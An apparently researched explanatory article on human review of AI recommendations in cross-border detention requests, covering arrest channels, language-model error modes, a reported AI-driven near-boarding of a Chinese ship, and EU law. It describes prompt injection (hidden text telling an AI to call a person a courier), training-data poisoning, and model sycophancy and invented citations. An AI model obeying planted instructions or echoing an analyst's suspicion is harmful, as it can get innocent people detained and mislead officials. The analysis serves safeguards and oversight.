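# Human review of AI recommendations before a government acts: the case of cross-border detention requests

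## How one country asks another to detain someone, and where a language model comes in

Human review of an AI recommendation means that someone with the power to reject the recommendation examines it before anyone acts on it. Whether to require this review is a question wherever governments use AI to make judgements about people, and it is especially hard when the AI recommends having someone arrested abroad, because the police who make the arrest have usually seen little of the evidence. A detention request, in which one state or service asks another state to hold a person, may travel under a treaty, through the police organisation Interpol, or as a private message between two intelligence services. Some of these routes require a judge's warrant, but others require no document prescribed by a treaty.

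### Intelligence services and the power to arrest

An intelligence service collects and analyses information about threats to national security and passes it to people who can act on it. Scheinin (2010) surveyed national laws for the United Nations in *Compilation of good practices on legal and institutional frameworks and measures* and found that many states confine their services to this work. MI5, the British domestic service, says its staff have no power to detain or arrest people. It works with the police at home and with police forces and intelligence agencies overseas.

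The separation exists because police arrests are subject to safeguards. In most legal systems the police need reasonable suspicion, meaning facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed an offence, and the detainee can challenge the arrest in court. A service that worked in secret and also made arrests could hold people outside those rules, creating what Scheinin warned would be a "parallel enforcement system". Some states give their services arrest powers anyway. Scheinin advised them to keep the threshold of reasonable suspicion and never to allow detention simply to gather intelligence.

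A service that wants someone detained generally has to persuade a police force or prosecutor to do it at home, or a foreign government to do it abroad. For a request abroad, the service, or the police acting on its behalf, must choose a channel for sending it.

### Channels that depend on a warrant

A red notice is an alert that Interpol publishes at a member's request, asking police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a person. Interpol does not make arrests. Each member country has a National Central Bureau, usually an office within its police. Under Interpol's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2023), only these bureaus and international bodies with powers of criminal investigation and prosecution may request a red notice, so an intelligence service cannot request one in its own name. The offence must be a serious ordinary-law crime with a maximum penalty of at least two years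 in prison. For someone already convicted, the sentence, or what is left of it, must be at least six months. Interpol can waive the seriousness and penalty conditions in particularly important cases.

The bureau must also supply identifying details, a short account of the alleged crime with its time and place, the charge, the law, the penalty, and a reference to a valid arrest warrant or an equivalent judicial decision. It must supply a copy of the warrant only "whenever possible". Interpol's secretariat carries out a legal review before it publishes a notice. The most recent changes described in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) left these conditions in place. In November 2025, Interpol's General Assembly removed only the article on stolen works of art from the data rules.

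How quickly a red notice leads to custody depends on where the person is found. Interpol's rules set no deadline for reviewing a request before publication, though the request is already in a database, marked as unpublished, during the review. The US Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters* warns American prosecutors that many countries will arrest someone on a published notice alone. The department's *Provisional Arrests And International Extradition Requests*, an older guide now in its archive, says American law prohibits arrests based only on a foreign red notice and requires a treaty, a diplomatic request and an American warrant.

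Extradition treaties have their own faster procedure, the provisional arrest request, for cases in which assembling the papers would take too long. Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Extradition* (1957), the competent authorities of one state may in urgent cases ask another to arrest a person before they send the file. The request must name the offence, give its time and place, and state that a warrant or a conviction exists and that a full extradition request will follow. The receiving state may release the person if the file has not arrived within 18 days, and it may not extend the provisional arrest beyond 40 days. A person can therefore be detained for more than a month before the requesting state produces the warrant it cited.

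American practice is stricter for outgoing requests. One office in the US Department of Justice initiates every request for provisional arrest, and it asks prosecutors for a copy of the charging document and the arrest warrant. The department forbids prosecutors and agents to ask foreign counterparts directly for an arrest for extradition. It also prefers the slower, full request when the defendant is unlikely to flee, because time pressure may produce errors that damage the case. For incoming requests, the department's *Procedure When Provisional Arrest Requested* describes a prosecutor drafting a complaint immediately and a judge issuing the warrant, so a court can be involved even in urgent cases.

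The European Arrest Warrant has replaced extradition between members of the European Union. The warrant is a judicial decision, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that police services and ministries may not issue one, and that prosecutors may do so only if the executive cannot give them instructions in the particular case. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least 12 months, or a court must already have imposed a sentence of at least four months. In the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025), 26 member states reported issuing 14,071 warrants in 2023, only 79 of which concerned terrorism, and 25 states reported 7,555 arrests.

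In the same figures, courts took about 20 days on average to decide on surrender when the person consented and about 60 when the person did not. Those periods run from the arrest, so they don't measure how quickly a warrant leads to one. An arrest can come quickly. Eurojust's *European Arrest Warrant* describes how a rapidly issued warrant led to the arrest in Greece of a murder suspect wanted in Italy.

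### Diffusions, private messages and watchlists

A diffusion is an alert that a National Central Bureau sends directly to the Interpol members it chooses. Like a red notice, it can ask them to arrest or detain an accused or convicted person, but the conditions for sending it are lighter. A diffusion must meet Interpol's general conditions for storing data in its police databases, and the sending bureau is responsible for ensuring beforehand that the data are sound and lawful. Under Interpol's rules, a bureau *must* use a diffusion if its request does not qualify for a notice. The task force described in Interpol's *NDTF Factsheet Compliance Review* examines diffusions for wanted persons as well as red notices, but the provisions on sending a diffusion do not require a legal review like the one that must come before a red notice. *How INTERPOL Finds and Tracks People* (2026), written by lawyers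 in the National Law Review, calls diffusions "often faster and less formal", with similar consequences for the traveller.

An informal request doesn't have to go through a police bureau. One service sends a message to another, or an officer phones a liaison contact, and asks for someone to be stopped. The message may not even include a request, since saying that a dangerous person is on a certain flight will often be enough. These messages have no common form, and each state's own rules determine who may send them. Scheinin recommended that these rules require a written record and executive approval for sharing with serious human rights implications. Scheinin also recommended that services check outgoing information for accuracy, and either withhold anything doubtful or send it with an estimate of its error. These were only good practices, and Scheinin noted that very few states had adopted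 all of them. The UK government's *The Principles relating to the detention and interviewing of detainees overseas* (2019) gives guidance to British personnel, including on passing intelligence about detainees. According to IPCO's *Oversight of The Principles*, the aim is to keep that sharing within international human rights law.

The last channel is a watchlist, a list of names or documents against which border officers check travellers. The country or organisation that keeps the list decides who may add a name and on what evidence. The bar can be low, as Interpol's green notice suggests. This notice warns that a person may threaten public safety, and it rests on a law-enforcement authority's assessment, based on past convictions or "other reasonable grounds". An orange notice, for an imminent threat, rests on the same kind of assessment. Neither notice requires a warrant or is a request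 for arrest, and the receiving police take whatever measures their own law allows. A traveller may still be stopped at the airport, where checking a document takes seconds. The National Law Review reports that a match in Interpol's databases typically leads to secondary screening, further identity checks and a call to the local police. Detention is possible if local law permits it.

| Channel | Who may send it | What must support it | How fast it can lead to custody |
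|---|---|---|---|
| Red notice | National police bureau, or an international body with criminal powers | Serious offence, charge, reference to a warrant | After Interpol's review, once police find the person |
| Provisional arrest request | Authority competent under the treaty | Statement that a warrant or conviction exists and extradition papers will follow | Quickly; built for urgent cases |
| European Arrest Warrant | Court or independent prosecutor | The warrant itself, above a sentence threshold | Quickly, once police find the person |
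| Diffusion | National police bureau, or an international body with criminal powers | Interpol's general data conditions | As soon as a recipient acts on it |
| Informal request | Whoever the sender's own rules allow | No common requirement | Within hours, if the partner is willing |
| Watchlist entry | Whoever the list's rules allow | Varies; sometimes only an assessment | At the border check, if local law permits |

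The main difference between the top and bottom of this table is the warrant. To get one, a service or the police must normally make a case to someone outside the service who can refuse it. With an informal request or a watchlist entry, the first outsider to consider the case may be the officer at passport control. The law of that officer's country still applies and may well forbid the arrest, but the officer can judge only what the message contains.

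There are still legitimate reasons to use the informal routes. Some threats develop faster than a court can act, and a service may be unable to show a judge material that would expose a source. But the evidence in these cases is also the most likely to be fragmentary, so requests with weak evidence tend to be checked the least.

### What a language model does in this work

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given an instruction and some documents, it produces new text piece by piece. It can write translations, reports, letters and arguments because its training text includes them. A service can also connect a model to its databases so that the model can run searches and use the results. The output reads just as smoothly when the documents do not support it.

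Intelligence services say little about how they use such systems. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, quotes a 2024 statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6 that their agencies used AI for work ranging "from summarisation to ideation" to finding key information in large volumes of data. From leaks, procurement notices and public statements, the group infers that services also use AI to map relationships, track movements and identify targets. Its companion report on British agencies adds translation and profiling to the likely uses. Privacy International acknowledges that the companion report relied partly on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what the tools can do. There is no public information on how often this work leads to a detention request.

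A language model could be used at several stages. If it translates intercepted messages, an officer who does not know the language never reads the original words. It can summarise the file, which may run to thousands of pages. Someone must then decide whether the name in a message, the passenger in an airline booking and the person in a partner's report are the same person, and a model can propose that match. It can also rank people by how concerning they seem, which determines whose files nobody opens. Finally, it can draft the request, including the "succinct and clear description" of the wanted person's criminal activities that Interpol asks for, which is the sort of text language models write well.

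A language model may do several of these steps in one run. The officer then receives a single finished page that does not clearly separate the translation from the guess about identity.

### Information, recommendation and decision

For the purposes of review, an AI recommendation is any model output that proposes an action against a person or states a conclusion from which the action follows. For example, "Ask the authorities to hold the passenger" proposes an action. "The passenger is carrying money for an armed group" states a conclusion, which depends on how someone has read the records. "The passenger has flown to the same city four times since March" is information that someone can check against a record, so it is not a recommendation. A decision is the act by which an authorized official commits the service to sending the request.

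Interpol already requires its crime analysis reports to separate clearly the information it obtained from the conclusions it drew, and to give the sources and date of the analysis. The rule covers reports by Interpol's secretariat, not the files of national services, but it would be sensible to apply it to a language model's output as well.

The distinction between describing and recommending is harder to maintain in a summary. Suppose a model reduces 300 messages to five sentences, and four of them concern meetings with a suspected militant. The other 296 messages might be about a family wedding. The summary could be accurate and propose nothing, yet still steer an officer who reads only the summary towards one course of action. Wording can also steer an officer. "Delivered a package" and "acted as a courier" may describe the same event, but the second phrase implies that the person belongs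 to an organisation. A rule that required human review only for outputs labelled "recommendation" would miss both cases. A better test is whether an officer who accepted the text as true would have an obvious next step against a named person.

Services gather information in order to act on it, so this arguably makes almost everything a recommendation. Even a flight number can prompt an arrest if the officer already suspects the passenger. But a sentence calling the passenger a courier is different, because it gives the officer the suspicion itself. The line will sometimes be hard to draw, and in those cases the drawback of treating a summary as a recommendation is that it takes some of an officer's time.

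### The case of R.

In this hypothetical case, an intelligence service has intercepted messages in a language its duty officer does not read. It also holds the travel records of a traveller, R., and a report from a partner service in another country. The service's language model translates the messages, matches the names across the three sources and produces a one-page assessment that R. is a courier for an armed group. R.'s flight lands in a foreign capital in nine hours. The assessment includes a recommendation to ask the government there to hold R. on arrival, and a draft message to that country's intelligence service is attached.

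No prosecutor has charged R. and no court has issued a warrant, which rules out a red notice for now. The service cannot ask for provisional arrest either, because the request would have to state that a warrant exists. If both countries were in the European Union, a prosecutor could in principle open a case and seek a European Arrest Warrant before the plane landed, but the prosecutor or a judge would want to see the evidence, and the service may not be willing to show it. An arrest diffusion is also unavailable, because it is for people whom a state has accused or convicted. The remaining options are the draft message, a watchlist entry, or a warning notice if the police are prepared to adopt the assessment as their own.

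The duty officer can send the draft within minutes. The service first needs a named official, the deciding officer, to approve the request and take responsibility for it. The deciding officer has one page written by a language model and whatever part of the underlying file there is time to open.

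## How a model's recommendation can be wrong

The one-page assessment of R. could be wrong in several ways, and the page would look much the same in each case. The translation may be bad, the name match may have treated two people as one, or the model may have added a detail that none of the sources contains. Each kind of error shows up in a different part of the file, so a reviewer has to know where to look. For example, checking that every cited report exists will expose an invented report but miss a joke that was mistranslated.

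### Invented facts and citations

A language model generates text piece by piece, calculating how probable every possible continuation is and picking one. The pieces can be syllables or even smaller, as Clark notes in *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025), a commentary by a statistician who served as an intelligence officer with US special operations units. No step compares the finished sentence with the facts. A model trained on thousands of court citations can therefore produce a new one, with plausible names and a page number, whether or not the case exists. It can produce a date of birth or a sum of money the same way. This is usually called hallucination, a term the CIA's technology chief was already using about these models when Fortune (2024) reported on their spread through American intelligence agencies.

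In 2026, a US federal court found what looked like an example in a case about a man's release from immigration detention. Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026) reprints much of the court's order. An immigration judge had granted the man a $35,000 bond, but a federal rule automatically suspended it for up to 90 days during an appeal. He asked the court to find the suspension unconstitutional. In its response, the government cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, and quoted a passage saying that courts may not second-guess an immigration judge's bond decision.

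Judge Hala Jarbou looked up the citation and found that the page it gave falls in the middle of a different opinion, about commercial arbitration. She could find no Sixth Circuit case called *Taylor v. Hott*, and no federal case containing the quoted words. She inferred that generative AI had "likely" produced the citation, and warned the government about future filings but imposed no sanction. The citation did not affect the outcome, because the suspension had expired by then and she dismissed the man's petition as moot. The order concerns one citation and one detainee, although Techdirt's headline refers to "cases" and "detainees".

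An invented legal citation is easy to expose because it gives a specific page number, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up in a few minutes. The equivalent in an intelligence file is a message number or a reference to a partner's report, which only people with access to the right database can check. The foreign police officer who receives the request about R. has no such access. An invented detail with no reference is even harder to check, because the reviewer has to search the underlying messages for something that may not be there.

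This kind of error has probably become rarer. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the most capable recent models are less likely than older chatbots to make up results, though it gives no figures. A service can also reduce the problem by requiring the model to attach a passage from the file to each claim and using an ordinary program to confirm that the passage exists. *Taylor v. Hott* would have failed that test. But a real passage that doesn't support the claim would pass, as would a false statement that the model copied accurately from the file.

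### Two people under one name

Errors about names can begin before a model is involved. One Arabic name may appear as Muhammad, Mohamed or Mohammed, depending on who wrote it down. Different names can also end up with the same spelling. Hasan and Hassan are different names in Arabic, but officials often spell both "Hassan", and several Chinese surnames become "Li" in the Latin alphabet. A model that matches names across files has to allow some variation in spelling or it will miss real matches, but the more variation it allows, the more often it will match files that belong to different people.

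Older name-matching software has the same difficulty, but it typically returns a list of candidates with a score beside each. A language model writing an assessment may instead use one name throughout for both the passenger in the airline booking and the person in the intercepted messages, without indicating that the match is a guess.

Sometimes the file contains details that cannot all be true of one person, such as two different birth years, or a phone call made from one city while the caller was supposedly on a plane to another. More often, the sign that the file has mixed up two people is that only the name connects the sources. In R.'s case, a reviewer would want to see the name in its original script, and a passport number, birth date or phone number that appears in both the messages and the booking.

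### Slang and irony in translation

Slang and irony are difficult to translate because their meaning depends on who is talking to whom. "I'll kill him if he's late again" is usually an expression of annoyance, but a word-for-word translation can read as a threat. A model chooses each word of a translation partly based on everything else in its context, so a violent reading becomes more probable if the instructions mention an armed group and the other documents describe attacks.

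Suppose a cousin writes to R. about a grandmother's birthday, "Bring the sweets or we are all dead." A model might translate the sentence correctly but describe it in the assessment as an instruction to deliver a package under threat. The evidence against that reading is in the original conversation. For example, another relative might reply with a joke about the grandmother's temper, which would be an unlikely response to a real death threat.

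An officer who has only the English page cannot see any of this. Someone who reads the language has to look at the original and the messages before and after it. A second translation program may help to find the phrases a linguist should check, since a disagreement between the two translations suggests that the text is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

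### One source counted twice

The partner service may have based its report about R. on the same intercepted messages, which the first service had passed to it a month earlier. In that case the report adds no new evidence, although it looks like confirmation from abroad. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it long predates AI. A language model can make it worse because it works from the wording of documents, which may not show where the information came from. The model may then treat two differently worded accounts from the same source as accounts by two separate witnesses.

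An example with invented numbers shows how much counting one report twice can distort an estimate. Suppose the odds that R. is a courier start at 1 to 100, and a report like the partner's is ten times as likely to exist if R. is a courier as if R. is not. One such report raises the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9%. A second, independent report raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 1 to 10, but an officer who treats it as independent will raise the probability from 9% to 50% without any new evidence.

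Shared mistakes are the best clue that two reports are not independent. If both misspell the same hotel or give the same wrong date, one author probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third. If the reports share no mistakes, the reviewer has to find out where each author got the information. A foreign service may refuse to say, to protect its sources, and then it is safer to count the two reports as one.

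### Agreement with the analyst, and misplaced confidence

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a question that contains a suspicion tends to produce an answer that supports it. If the duty officer asks, "How is R. moving money for the group?", the answer will probably be an account of how R. moves money. Asking what the records show about R.'s travel leaves more room for an innocent explanation, such as R. having family in the city.

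Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A February 2026 Princeton paper on its effects, described in Defense One (2026), found that a popular chatbot's default way of talking to people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. It also tended to confine them to what they already believed. The finding is a reason to test systems built for intelligence analysts, which may behave better or worse than a popular chatbot.

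The evidence of sycophancy is in the record of what the analyst asked. If that record isn't sent with the assessment, the reviewer can't see that the suspicion came from the question. A reviewer who has the record can give the same file to the same model and ask what suggests that R. is *not* a courier. If the model makes a confident case in response to both questions, its answers mostly reflect what each question assumed.

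A model's stated confidence may also have little connection with how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements it marks as 90% certain are true. But a model generates the phrase "high confidence" in the same way as the rest of its text, and the phrase is common in reports of this type. A warning sign in a file is an even tone, with a guess about identity stated as firmly as a flight number. That tone may sway reviewers more than it should, since researchers at Wharton, also cited by Defense One, found that people spent less and less time scrutinising such output.

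A service could measure calibration by running the model on several hundred old cases with known outcomes, grouping the answers by stated confidence, and counting how many in each group were right. It would need to use its own cases, because good calibration on public test questions may not carry over to intercepted messages in a regional dialect.

The overall confidence figure can be misleading even when the figure for each step is accurate. The evidence supports the conclusion that R. is a courier only if the translation, the name match and the interpretation of the messages are all right. If each is 90% likely to be right and they are independent, the conclusion is about 73% likely. An assessment that gives 90% as its overall confidence has probably reported the confidence for one step as if it covered all three.

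### Material planted for the model

Someone who wants R. arrested could put false material where a model will process it. A forged message or a fake social media account can deceive a human analyst too, but a model takes in far more material than analysts could vet by hand. Fortune described an AI search product that covered Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord in 100 languages and helped to identify "key people". It was sold by a company whose customers included two unnamed intelligence agencies. Almost anyone can post on those sites. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that hostile actors with simple AI tools were already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

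Another source of error is prompt injection, an attack that works only on models. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it must analyse as one continuous text, so a sentence inside a document can act as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI system to describe a named person as a courier. An attacker can also plant material earlier, in the text developers use to train a model, and Fortune's article warned that adversaries might poison models in this way.

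Hidden instructions usually remain in the original file, where a program can search for them, so the service should keep that file as well as the text an analyst saw on screen. Planted facts are harder to recognise. A group of accounts that all appeared in the same week and make the same allegation is suspicious, but a patient forger will avoid such an obvious pattern. Poisoned training text leaves no trace in R.'s file. A reviewer's most useful check is to set aside everything in the file that an outsider could have put there and see whether a case against R. remains.

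### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. The report, which had circulated across the US military, stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

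The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific, asked a chatbot about intelligence the command held related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to CNN, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot's answer wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

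The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated it as one and began planning to intercept the ship.

Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation was due to begin, after it had passed through the analyst's command and reached the people preparing to act. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, The Maritime Executive reports.

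Every detail of this account comes from anonymous sources, and some details have more sources than others. According to CNN's text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

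CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed a threat (Menon, 2026, *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*). It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. The evidence that the report was wrong is what officials concluded at the time, as anonymous sources described it months later. That is reasonably good evidence, since the military cancelled an operation because of it, but it is weaker than a search of the ship's hold would be.

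No official account had appeared when the story broke. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment; Raw Story says they declined, while Schuler says they did not respond. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an agency report in The Straits Times, adds that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, had not yet answered questions.

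Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), attributes the aborted operation to "potential AI-hallucination" and relies on the public reporting. It also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, the model may have processed its data correctly and still been wrong because the data was out of date. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

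The chatbot may have hallucinated the ship's cargo, but because it combined public information with secret intercepts, it could also have confused two ships, mistranslated a technical term or followed a suspicion in the analyst's question. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the exact question and the passages the chatbot retrieved. If commanders received only the finished report, they had neither. Using AI to format the report probably made the error harder to find, since a standard format removes odd wording and layout that might have prompted someone to ask where the text came from.

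The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. Boarding a ship is slow and takes aircraft and armed teams, and many people have a reason to ask about the evidence before anyone reaches the deck. By contrast, a request to detain R. takes one message, and another government's personnel carry it out, so the kind of late check that saved the operation at sea might never happen.

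### Why most flags from bulk screening are wrong

A near miss shows that an error is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often errors happen. Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the people it is meant to find are a small enough share of those it screens.

Suppose a service uses a model to screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. The model finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 targets, misses 5, and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent people. Of the roughly 1,095 people flagged, only 8.7% are real targets.

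The base rate is the share of real targets in the screened group. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of targets that the model finds and *f* the share of innocent people that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* × (1 − *p*) makes up most of the denominator, and it shrinks only if *f* does. The table gives some variations, all with invented figures.

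| Who the model screens | Targets found | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people, 100 of them targets | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| The same people | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9.1% |
| The same people | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 people under investigation, 200 of them targets | 95% | 0.1% | 190 | about 1 | 99.6% |
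| The same people under investigation | 95% | 20% | 190 | 160 | 54% |

Finding every target barely improves the list, while wrongly flagging a tenth as many people improves it a great deal, though about half the names are still wrong. The first three rows describe bulk screening, in which a model searches a large population that nobody had particular reason to suspect, such as airline passengers.

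The 8.7% figure doesn't apply to people the service is already investigating for other reasons. In the fourth row, one person in five is a real target before the model flags anyone, and nearly every flag is right. A service might reasonably object that the 8.7% figure has little to do with its daily work, much of which concerns people it already suspects.

The objection is correct about the base rate, but the fourth row also assumes that the model wrongly flags innocent suspects as rarely as it does members of the general public, which is unlikely. Innocent people come under investigation because they share something with a target, such as a relative in the group or frequent trips to the same city, and the model will use those same facts. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, as in the last row, only a little over half of its flags are correct. A service can only learn how well the model performs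 on suspects by testing it on people under investigation.

Running the list through a second check can remove almost all the wrong flags if that check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. In the first row, it would reduce the 1,000 wrong flags to about 1 while keeping 90 of the 95 correct ones. Running the same model again on the same file won't do this, because it will repeat many of its mistakes. The second check needs different evidence, for much the same reason that a copied report shouldn't count as a second source.

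R.'s place in the table depends on how the model found R. If the service was already watching R. for good reasons, the last two rows are the closer comparison. But if the model took a name from the intercepted messages and searched airline bookings for it, then R. came out of a bulk search, even if the messages are about a real courier. Suppose 20 passengers that month had names that fit the spelling. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that R. is the courier is at most 1 in 20, and lower if the courier might not have flown.

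## What the law already requires, and where intelligence services are exempt

Several laws already require a person to check a computer's conclusion about someone before officials act on it. They apply only when the computer's output plays a large enough part in the decision, and each law words that threshold differently. Many also contain a national security exemption, which frees intelligence or defence bodies from some or all of the law's duties. The request to hold R. could therefore fall outside a law because an officer signed it or because an intelligence service sent it.

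### Checking matches in airline bookings

The existing rule closest to R.'s case concerns airline passengers. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking records to a special unit in each member state. The unit compares them with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A member of its staff must review each automated match individually before the unit passes it to the police. The police may not take a decision that harms the passenger solely because of the automated result.

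A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In its June 2022 ruling on the case, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The Court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, in which at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated processing turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. That error rate is lower than in the invented bulk-screening example, where more than nine flags in ten were wrong. However, the figure counts only the matches that reviewers rejected, so it misses any wrong matches they accepted.

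The Court also required clear and precise rules for reviewers, with objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the system did not discriminate. The unit must keep records that allow others to verify the review. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the police should prefer the reviewer's where appropriate. In a legal challenge, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do the same unless state security prevents it.

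The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. A language model does not change between files once its developers have stopped training it, so this part of the ruling may not exclude it. But the Court also objected that nobody may be able to work out why an opaque program flagged a particular passenger. That objection applies to a language model whether or not it is still being trained.

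Belgium had also allowed its unit to process the records for the monitoring work of its intelligence services. The Court held that states may use data collected under the directive only for its listed purposes of fighting terrorist offences and serious crime. An intelligence service that wants these records is therefore subject to the ruling's limits, but one that obtained R.'s travel history another way may not be.

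### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a broader rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of permitted cases, but its draft kept the word "solely".

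Police work falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state may pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must contain safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention. An arrest has an adverse legal effect, so whether Article 11 applies to one depends mainly on how much of the decision a person made.

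If the deciding officer reads the page about R. and signs the request, the service can argue that the decision was not based *solely* on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an officer may have both and still sign the request without opening the file.

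In December 2023 the Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay a loan, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could not find out how the score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and the agency would have no duty to explain.

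The assessment of R. resembles that score because one organisation produces it and another, the airport police, would act on it with little else to rely on. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the assessment could count as the decision even though a police officer makes the arrest. However, SCHUFA was about consumer credit and the GDPR, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to the police directive, which has similar wording but a different purpose.

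A larger obstacle to applying either law to an intelligence service is that neither covers activities outside the scope of EU law. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member state, and the police directive's preamble excludes the work of agencies dealing with national security. The Court of Justice limited this exemption in 2020, when it ruled that a government ordering telecom companies to hand over data cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security, because the companies are still subject to EU law. But when a service analyses its own intercepts with its own tools, national law governs the work.

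If R. lands in an EU capital, the local police must comply with Article 11, even though the foreign service that sent the message does not have to. The officers who have seen the least evidence must therefore make a real decision.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It regulates systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, including some police and border work, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system.

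This is mostly a duty to make oversight possible. A service could have a system that lets staff override its recommendations, but staff might never examine those recommendations closely enough to do so. The Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't generally require a fresh review of the evidence behind each output. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on the companies providing the systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias.

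A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But *Article 14* does not require the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these areas. The two-person rule would not help R. in any case, because the model matched a name rather than a face.

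None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says these include systems used in law enforcement. For AI that forms part of products already under EU safety laws, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

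Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The exemption can therefore cover a private contractor working only on national security. An intelligence service that also uses its model for ordinary police investigations cannot claim the exemption for that work, because the model is no longer used exclusively for national security. How the law applies is less clear when the service keeps the model to itself and sends the police only the output. The police are then using the output for law enforcement, but they may have no access to the system that someone is supposed to oversee under Article 14.

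### The British rules for intelligence services

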